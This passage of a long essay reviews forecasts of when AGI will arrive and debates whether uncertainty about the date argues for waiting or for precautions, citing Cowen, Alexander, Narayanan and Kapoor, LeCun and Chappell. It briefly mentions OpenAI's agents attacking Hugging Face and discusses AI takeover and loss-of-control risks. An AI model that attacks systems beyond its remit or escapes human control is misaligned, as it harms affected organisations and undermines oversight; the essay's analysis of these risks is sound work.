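Alexander thinks there is an even chance that more than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing even half of them, because of regulation and the time it takes to fit new systems into workplaces. People planning for unemployment need the later date, while those worried about losing control of AI need the earlier one, or one earlier still. In another post in his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz adds the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change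 the outcome, and which could come well before most people notice any difference in their lives.

The gap a forecaster expects between milestones depends on how much they think AI will speed up AI research. Lifland and colleagues think automated researchers would quickly produce better successors, so they put a superhuman researcher and the automation of all office work within months of each other. Erdil doubts that progress would speed up so much. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store, but his median date for full automation is thirteen years later.

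The widest gap in the table is around twenty years, and differences in definition don't explain it. The AI Futures Project gives the earlier date even though its last milestone is harder to reach. That milestone requires AI to outdo top experts at virtually everything, while the Forecasting Research Institute's requires it to outdo 90% of professionals at non-physical work.

### Conditions and old answers

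The AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Suppose that, on the same assumption, a forecaster sees a 50% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. If she also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, her overall probability is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. A charity with no influence over the companies should plan on the 40%, but a government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 50%, which is the probability if it doesn't impose one.

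The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if most of its panellists agree AGI exists before 2100, which the panel gives an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the 50% chance a median represents gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050. This arithmetic is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

Some forecasts are also out of date. The panel answered in April and May, and the AI Impacts researchers answered in December 2024. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by a year or more between August and November, so part of the gap between its forecasts and the panel's may come from six months of news. The panel's next survey will show how much of the gap this explains.

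### What the forecasters really disagree about

On Patel's podcast, Erdil and Kokotajlo debated when AGI will arrive and differed mainly over one mechanism, called a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of computer chips stays fixed, but better AI finds ways to use those chips more efficiently for AI research, which produces still better AI. If each round brings a large enough improvement, the field could make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

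Kokotajlo puts the probability that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 slightly above 50%, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He thinks AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly. He and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either probability would justify having a serious plan.

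People who read the same new evidence also reach different conclusions. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

### The shape the forecasts share

Most forecasters who publish a full distribution give one that rises quickly to a peak within a few years and then falls slowly over decades. When Ord described Kokotajlo's forecast in a Forethought essay in March, it peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own interval begins nine years before his median and ends 88 years after it.

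This shape arises partly because an error about the speed of progress multiplies or divides the expected time. If someone expects the remaining work to take ten years but could be wrong by a factor of three either way, it might take a little over three years or as many as thirty. The range then extends about seven years before the central date and twenty years after it. Alexander also keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything."

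When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely single year comes before the median, and people easily confuse the two. *AI 2027* later added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year at publication and that its medians were somewhat later. Many media outlets had reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. According to Ord, some people will call it discredited if 2027 passes without incident, even though it had given that outcome better-than-even odds.

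Ord thinks almost everyone should hold a wide distribution over AGI dates, for two reasons. First, informed people from different fields disagree, and a narrow forecast requires near-certainty that most of them are wrong. When two equally capable people disagree, each should expect the other to be right about half the time. Second, the experts' ranges are wide. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a good deal, and Ord suggests that averaging the curves would be a reasonable approach.

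This argument is weaker if some of the experts have much better records than others, or if many of them rely on the same evidence. It also doesn't determine how much weight each expert should get in the average. But it does mean that anyone with a narrow forecast needs some reason, beyond their own confidence, to think they can predict better than the others.

### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. A few years before *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of remote workers was 2027. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines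 forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about the change contained substantial errors.

By April the dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They estimate this date from models' time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. They now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed before. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone moved his date about six months earlier.

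In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and introduced a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They wanted an alternative to methods based on time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would.

The November change was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Both moved their estimates to 2027, mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. The group attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

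The group tried several ways of projecting from there, and the results ranged from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Several of the methods rely on the same METR estimate or on figures from inside Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If those inputs were too high, the methods would go wrong together. The group said it had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors. Its model had given a 4% chance to a result that then occurred, so either something unusual happened or the model was wrong. The group is still working out what was wrong with it, so the new dates are provisional.

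A reliable forecaster can still revise their forecasts, but if they take in evidence properly, they shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go. If they could, they should have made it already. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people reacted too slowly. On Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about fifty years to about five within five years. The AI Futures Project fits the standard better, since it moved its forecast later and then earlier.

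### Predictions that came too early

AI researchers have expected to succeed soon since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older predictions that had already failed.

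A date fifteen to twenty-five years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will remember to check. This record applies at least as well to the later dates in the table as to forecasts that AGI will come soon, though people usually cite it against the latter. The year 2042 was about 17 years away when the AI Impacts researchers answered, and 2050 was 24 years away for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. People will at least be able to check a forecast for 2027 soon.

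The record is also skewed toward failures, because a prediction of early AGI is proven wrong when its date passes, while a 1965 prediction that AGI would take 300 years would not yet have been proven wrong. The failures still show that expertise in AI has not made people good at predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Forecasts that came too late

Recent forecasts of specific results have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with eighteen months of results. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and later joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

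| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
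| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about the mathematics and programming tests. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario.

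The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result and may take several years to do so. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by December 2027 at 7%.

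That 2054 date also casts doubt on the same survey's 2042 date for AGI. Machines that did every task better than people would also be better at mathematics, so they should solve such problems at least as soon as people could. Yet in the typical answers, machines surpass people at everything twelve years before AI surpasses them at one kind of mathematics, so many respondents can't have compared the two questions.

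Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, he was unsure whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster rate continued. Second, he misjudged how test scores rise. On the kind of curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score may need little further progress to reach a high one.

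His misses are therefore less independent than they look, since a single mistake about the pace of progress would produce most of them. Eighteen months is also a short time over which to test forecasts. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd also thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

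AI progressing faster than forecast on these tests does not confirm any date for AGI. Developers can score mathematics answers and code automatically, which makes such tasks easier to test and to train for, but much professional work has no set of correct answers to check against. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than projections from the tests imply. A forecaster who expected progress on FrontierMath to take three years longer than it did could still be right that AGI is decades away, if no test measures the abilities AI still lacks.

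### How far to believe company leaders

Leaders of AI companies know about systems that the public has not seen, but they also stand to gain investors from dramatic claims, as Ng pointed out. Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of this date, the only official one from an AI company that its author knew of. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a wider range in February 2025, when he said such systems would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030."

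Todd found that company leaders were the main group to have been too optimistic, though only slightly. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen would have been a good forecast. Nobody has tested whether the same ratio holds over longer periods, but if it does, Anthropic's forecast implies a date between now and about 2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if nobody at the AI companies expected automated coding before 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen by then. The fact that some of their researchers do expect it must therefore count slightly in favour. Some people with a stake in the industry give later dates, such as Erdil, who works for Google DeepMind and whose median is 2040. Christiano, who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, does give an early date, but he uses it to argue for slowing down, which would not obviously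 help OpenAI's sales.

### Whether these timelines are short

The meaning of "short timeline" has changed. Ord cites an observation by Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a short timeline meant about ten to twenty years. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years and thought it might not arrive this century. By that older standard, every central date in the table up to AI Impacts' 2042 counts as a short timeline. Only the Forecasting Research Institute's date is more than twenty years away, and it is still less than thirty.

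Ten or twenty years until AGI now counts as a long timeline. By that standard, Ord, Erdil and the AI Impacts researchers have long timelines, while the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Legg have short ones.

Neither label shows how likely a person thinks AGI is in the next few years. Ord and Erdil both have medians more than ten years away, but Ord puts about 10% on transformative AI by early 2029, and Erdil puts about 20% on AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts more than 50% on the same milestone as Erdil. Ord's milestone is slightly different, but averaging the three forecasts, much as he suggests doing with the 2023 forecasts, gives at least 27%.

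## Whether an unknown date is a reason to wait

Someone can accept a one in four chance that AGI arrives before 2029 and still think that acting on it now would be a mistake. Few people who argue for waiting claim to know that AGI is far away. Some say that nobody can foresee what it would do, or that estimates of the danger are too weak to justify costly policies. Others say that there is nothing useful to work on yet, or that acting early would do harm. In their strongest form, some of these arguments would rule out every precaution, while others apply only to measures that restrict what people may do.

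### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology. Nobody foresaw that printing in Europe would help bring about both the scientific revolution and the Wars of Religion, or where fossil fuels would lead. Cowen therefore favored "radical agnosticism" about AI. He considered every specific future unlikely, including human extinction, and saw no reason to single that one out.

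He also denied that people could choose to keep things as they were. Americans had lived for decades with little radical technological change and with their country dominant abroad, and he expected both to end whatever anyone did about AI. Since the upheaval was coming anyway, he argued, Americans should at least get the benefits of AI in return.

Scott Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, used the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He had trouble working out what a stronger version of the argument would be and considered three possibilities.

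One argument for waiting starts from base rates. Things that might kill everyone almost never do, so anyone who expects AI to do it needs strong evidence, and nobody has strong evidence about something so uncertain. Alexander responds by asking the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. There is no base rate for such ships because none has ever come before, yet few people would conclude that they had nothing to worry about. Substitutes for the missing base rate can give almost any answer. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Neither comparison is close, because inventions like the printing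 press have no plans of their own and *Homo habilis* did not design its successor.

Past AI models provide another base rate. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader quotes the argument that safety advocates were alarmed by models trained with 10²³ operations, and then by models trained with 10²⁴, and that both turned out to be safe. This is good evidence about models of those sizes but much weaker evidence about later ones, because the harm people fear depends on abilities that the earlier models lacked.

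Another reading of Cowen relies on counting possibilities. The aliens might be missionaries or scientists, or might have died long ago, and someone who lists a hundred such possibilities could give the deadly one a 1% chance. Listing two hundred would halve that estimate without changing anything about the ship. Different scenarios can also lead to the same outcome. Suppose there are thirty ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, and no two can happen together. The chance of a catastrophe is then 30%, even though Cowen would be right that each specific scenario is unlikely.

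The remaining reading Alexander considers is that people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it exists. He compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic. By his account, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence the virus spread between humans, but there was no evidence that it didn't either, because nobody had done a study.

His own rule of giving a 50% probability to any statement he knows nothing about is also doubtful. People usually know something about a real event, and trying to sound modest can make their estimates badly wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows little about volcanoes. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a supervolcanic eruption in the next fifty years, so he gives an eruption a 5% chance. The best scientific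 estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's estimate about 700 times too high.

Alexander shows that uncertainty cannot make a danger small, but it cannot make one large either. He estimated at the time that there was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and that estimate needed separate arguments, which his reply to Cowen did not give.

### The illusion of predictability

Cowen's strongest point is about how people arrive at such estimates. He wrote that destruction is easy to describe, while how a whole society holds together is hard to explain, so people who argue about the future at length grow steadily more pessimistic. In his view, they also come to believe that they can foresee the future. Alexander quotes this passage but doesn't answer it directly.

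Long arguments do deserve some suspicion. Cowen mocks a nine-part case for AI risk, and if each of nine independent steps has an 80% chance of being right, there is only a 13% chance that all of them are. A reader who agreed with each step may feel much surer than that. Titotal adds that members of a close community tend to settle near the first number a respected member gives. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* points out that people can argue that many technologies will lead to unforeseen catastrophe, including video games so absorbing that nobody has children. This makes the same kind of argument less persuasive when it is applied to AI.

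Multiplying the chances of each step can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver assumed that Trump had to survive six stages and had a 50% chance at each. But the stages were probably linked, since a candidate strong enough to pass the early ones was likely to pass the later ones too.

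In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament that tested something close to Cowen's claim. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction, with money for those who succeeded. If long argument reliably made people pessimistic, the sceptics should have become more worried. But few participants changed their minds, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), and the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. The test is imperfect, because Cowen was thinking of people who mostly argue with those who already agree with them.

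Cowen makes long-range predictions of his own. He expected AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms, and he thought no international agreement was possible. If arguing creates an illusion of predictability, people should trust every detailed story less, including the reassuring ones. They would then spread their probabilities over more outcomes, some of them disastrous.

Even Cowen did not use the argument against all precautions. He objected to halting or slowing AI, but he supported work on aligning it with human intentions and had funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He expected to be asked whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and replied that people would soon face that uncertainty whatever they did. But passengers who have to fly still have reason to prefer a plane that engineers have checked, and to wait for it if the wait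 is short. Cowen's agnosticism is therefore compatible with precautions that have small downsides, and his case against more burdensome ones depends on how much harm he thinks they would do.

### Whether the probabilities can support policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to governments using forecasts of extinction risk to restrict people's freedom, though not to academics making the forecasts or companies using them. They say that a government must justify such restrictions to the public, and that a forecaster can offer only past cases, a tested model or personal judgement as justification.

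Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of other species that built superintelligent machines. Astronomers don't need records of past catastrophes, because they have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough physics to work out how often much larger ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable way to use the harm AI does today to estimate the chance of extinction.

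Even plentiful data may not give a reliable estimate for events much larger than any recorded. Titotal takes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extends the curve to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction within fifty years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a very slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

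That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. How the question is asked can matter even more. Titotal describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the same chance as a percentage, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer in the same form. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. At the other extreme, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

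A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show whether to believe their forecasts about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%.
2. G's predictions are therefore wrong for only about 1% of events, and by no more than one percentage point.
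3. Under one standard scoring rule, this gives F an average advantage of roughly 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. Luck makes the scores on individual events vary by thousands of times as much.
4. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of predictions, so it would take around a hundred million predictions to show that F is better.

So somebody who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can have almost as good a record as somebody who doesn't. But a careful checker would need fewer than a hundred million events, since nearly all of those are unaffected by G's error. The checker could collect 2,000 events that G had put at 1%. About 10 of them would happen, when G's figure implies 20, and luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large. This method works only for kinds of rare event that people can observe by the thousand, so it can't be used for extinction.

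The argument applies much less to the date of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, because there are enough milestones to show who forecasts well. They object to how the milestones are defined. They agreed with Metaculus forecasters who gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Their main doubt is about the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe.

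*Red teaming existential risk from AI* treats any question as unanswerable if it is about something more than a decade away and depends on several assumptions. It recommends that governments deal with near-term harms instead. Many forecasters now see a substantial chance of AGI within ten years, so that advice no longer excludes AGI.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. When they call a risk "negligible", readers can interpret the word very differently. Her example was a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article arguing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

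Numbers also help people work out in advance what should change their minds. Suppose AI helps someone black out the American power grid. Someone who had expected this should hardly change their estimate of the wider danger, while someone who had thought it almost impossible should change theirs a great deal.

History contains many invasions, so the Ukraine example does not show that anyone can forecast extinction. Hickman argues more convincingly that governments have to divide their money among asteroids, climate change and AI, and cannot do that without some view of how likely each disaster is.

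A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the more damaging objection that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that prediction also has no reference class, tested model or forecasting record behind it. If such predictions are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to justify confidence that restrictions would do harm or that AI is safe.

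Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Many people would accept that as a principle of government, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. Applied strictly, it would also forbid some restrictions until there was evidence from a disaster. They concede at the start of their essay that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence.

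Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which it cannot work out from the probability of catastrophe alone, however accurate the forecast. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth may be tiny because people would deflect it, so the low chance is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. The calculation is harder for AI because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, and nobody knows what the risk would be if they didn't.

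In April 2023, Cowen also asked on his blog, Marginal Revolution, for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI was high, and he could not find one. Cotra and Davidson had published models by then, but those estimated when AGI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that safety researchers had written too few formal papers, but he doubted that a model would help much. He thought that anyone who finds the danger credible should want people to investigate it, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

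More recently, Cowen has challenged worried people to bet by buying put options, contracts that pay out when share prices fall (*Mistakes in financial economics*, Marginal Revolution, 2026). Matthew Yglesias (2026) replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, and that buying shares in the chip company Nvidia had paid off well. A worried person also has good reasons to refuse the bet. If share prices boom until a sudden catastrophe, the payout comes too late to spend. Options also expire on a fixed date, so someone who doesn't know when to expect a catastrophe has to keep buying new ones. Refusing to buy them is therefore weak evidence that someone isn't worried.

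Ngo's answer shows that the argument from unreliable numbers applies to some measures more than others. The case for funding some research into a danger is much the same whether the risk is 10% or 90%, but the case for banning a technology may not be. Unreliable estimates therefore justify a higher standard of proof for coercive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. The reader who objected to their essay wanted those policies to help if the risk is high too. Some policies will do both, but one mild enough to be worth having when the risk is negligible may be too weak when it is high.

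### Whether there is anything to work on yet

Yann LeCun, like Ng, has argued that safety work must wait until people know what sort of machine they are dealing with, and that engineers will then make it safe by gradual refinement. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him comparing present concerns to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Until there is a halfway credible design, he says, people are "discussing the sex of angels". PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that in 2023 he called the debate about existential risk very premature until somebody had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat.

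LeCun also says that mistakes along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. This is a prediction about how an unknown machine will fail. If it is too early to discuss the machine's design, we can't yet be sure that people would survive its faults.

Some precautions also depend much less than others on the technology's design. Nobody in 1920 could have tested a turbojet's blades, but a government could have trained accident investigators and required airlines to report crashes. Both would have been useful whatever engine came next. For AI, comparable measures include training safety researchers and giving inspectors a legal right to enter laboratories. Methods for correcting a particular kind of model are more likely to become obsolete.

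The record of early safety work is mixed. Its clearest technical success is the training method that Christiano helped invent. People repeatedly choose the better of two outputs from a system, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to produce outputs that the second program rates highly. Christiano and his colleagues published the method in 2017 after testing it on video games and simulated robots. Five years later, OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions. This is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can do useful safety work before the relevant systems exist.

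Having people choose the better of two outputs is only a partial solution. It may fail with a system much more able than its judges, because people can't reliably choose between two outputs if they don't understand either. Other results were limited. In April 2023 Ngo knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk, although people had been discussing the subject for about twenty years. The early work also didn't give companies a reliable way to control their systems, as became clear when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

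The largest effect of early concern about AI may have been to help start major AI companies, an effect that nobody wanted. Cowen's blog quotes a comment by Habryka, who helps run the rationalist forum LessWrong. Habryka thought that ideas about AI alignment, and the communities around them, had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He believed this had considerably changed when AGI would arrive, and he would have felt better about a world without the three companies, though he was quite uncertain. Cowen also thought the early work had made a difference, but he was more cheerful about it and congratulated the movement on its influence.

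Cowen also concluded from it that nobody takes a real interest in safety until AI makes progress. If so, safety spending before that progress will have little public support. But AI has now made progress. If AGI grows out of present systems, researchers can already study something close to it, and LeCun's condition no longer holds. If he is right that large language models are a dead end, some of what researchers learn from them won't apply to AGI. His argument is then a reason to put off work that depends on an unknown design, but not work on present systems or measures that would suit almost any design.

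### What early action costs, and how it can backfire

Precautions have drawbacks as soon as they begin, whether or not AGI would have been dangerous. The drawbacks are small for a research grant and can be very large for a halt. Cowen expects immense benefits from cheap and plentiful intelligence, including help against other dangers to humanity, and a halt would delay them all. Rules can hold up even a finished technology for years. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that regulation has delayed Waymo's driverless cars by about five years. Rules that restrict the use of AI also do little about the danger if companies go on developing more capable systems in private.

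Some costs are political. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, links to a discussion in which he argues that people worried about AI are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. He also expected warnings of doom to put national security officials in charge of AI, and doubted that the people giving the warnings would like that. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* criticizes supporters of a worldwide pause in training for never mentioning such trade-offs.

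Like Ng, LeCun suspects that large companies would use early rules against their competitors. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports his warning of "regulatory capture", in which companies get rules written to suit themselves. At the time he worked for Meta, which was giving its own models away. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) supports slowing down, but says that company leaders who call for a slowdown may want to form a cartel or head off outside regulation. Banks, drug manufacturers and nuclear power companies also try to bend the rules in their favour, but governments still regulate them because their industries can do enormous damage. The risk of capture is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules and who checks them.

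Rivals are a harder problem. In 2023 Cowen thought America would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem if it waited, and in March 2026 he argued in The Free Press that America's enemies would not slow AI development even if its own government did. Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, applies similar reasoning to companies. He argues that safety measures such as closer monitoring during training take money and time, which a company can spare only if it is ahead. If the leading companies paused on their own, those behind would catch up, and the whole field would take greater risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, while Christiano sees a high risk of AI taking over in that time.

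Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives the strongest reply to these worries. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. She also thinks the world would be very unlikely to stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about that to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

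Grace's comparison works if the person is clearly on fire, which is part of what people dispute about AI. It also works better for effects of a halt that can be reversed. A country that halts AI development can restart later, but it may not regain a lead it lost to a less careful rival, and a delayed treatment cannot help patients who have already died. Her argument is therefore strongest for a halt that all the main developers join, since nobody would then overtake them.

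Predictions that a precaution will backfire are as uncertain as predictions of catastrophe. The argument that a pause would make AI more dangerous assumes that rivals would keep going, catch up, and then be less careful. Each step is plausible, but anyone who distrusts long arguments for AI risk should distrust this one equally.

The risk of backfire also varies greatly between precautions. The first of Dario Amodei's recent proposals, as The Irish Times lists them, is for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, check their safety practices and report incidents. This places little burden on companies, gives rivals hardly any advantage and is easy to reverse. His second proposal is for leading companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the fear of a cartel applies most strongly to this one. The third is cooperation with authoritarian governments,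 which would answer the objection about rivals only if each side could check that the other was keeping its word.

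## Whether an unknown date is a reason for caution

People who reject the arguments for waiting still need an argument for acting. A danger with an unknown date might be too unlikely, too distant or too hard to influence to justify spending money on it today. Anyone who thinks the unknown date is itself a reason for caution has to explain how not knowing the date makes early precautions more valuable.

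### Chappell's minimal argument

The philosopher Richard Chappell wrote his minimal argument, in January 2026, for people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all. When other philosophers dismissed the danger, he often couldn't tell whether they thought the risk was negligible or thought people should ignore it anyway. He considered both views unreasonable. His argument, which he headed *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, has four premises:

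1. Superintelligence is only a matter of time. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody should assume that politics will. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive its arrival.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a credible danger that people will gradually lose control of their future.
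4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

From these he concludes that investigation and precautions are urgent, but not what form they should take.

The first premise drew the most objections. The commenter fergusq argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so each one starts with a chance far below 1%, and saw little evidence for a higher chance this decade. Most of the ideas behind today's models are old, and fergusq counted only one major innovation in the past ten years, the transformer design of 2017. Fast early progress had misled people before. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and it took another century to build the first general-purpose digital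 computer.

Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already had startling progress, and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon, than in one picked at random. He suggested imagining a list of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, and thought no credible list could leave out the present one. If superintelligence comes at the end of one of those hundred periods, and nobody can tell which, the chance that it is this one is 1%. Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon stall and still have allowed for the 1% chance that it would not.

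Another commenter used a different method to reach a similar figure. They started with a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. They cut this to a fifth for the coming decade, and thought the remaining 0.5% was still worth worrying about.

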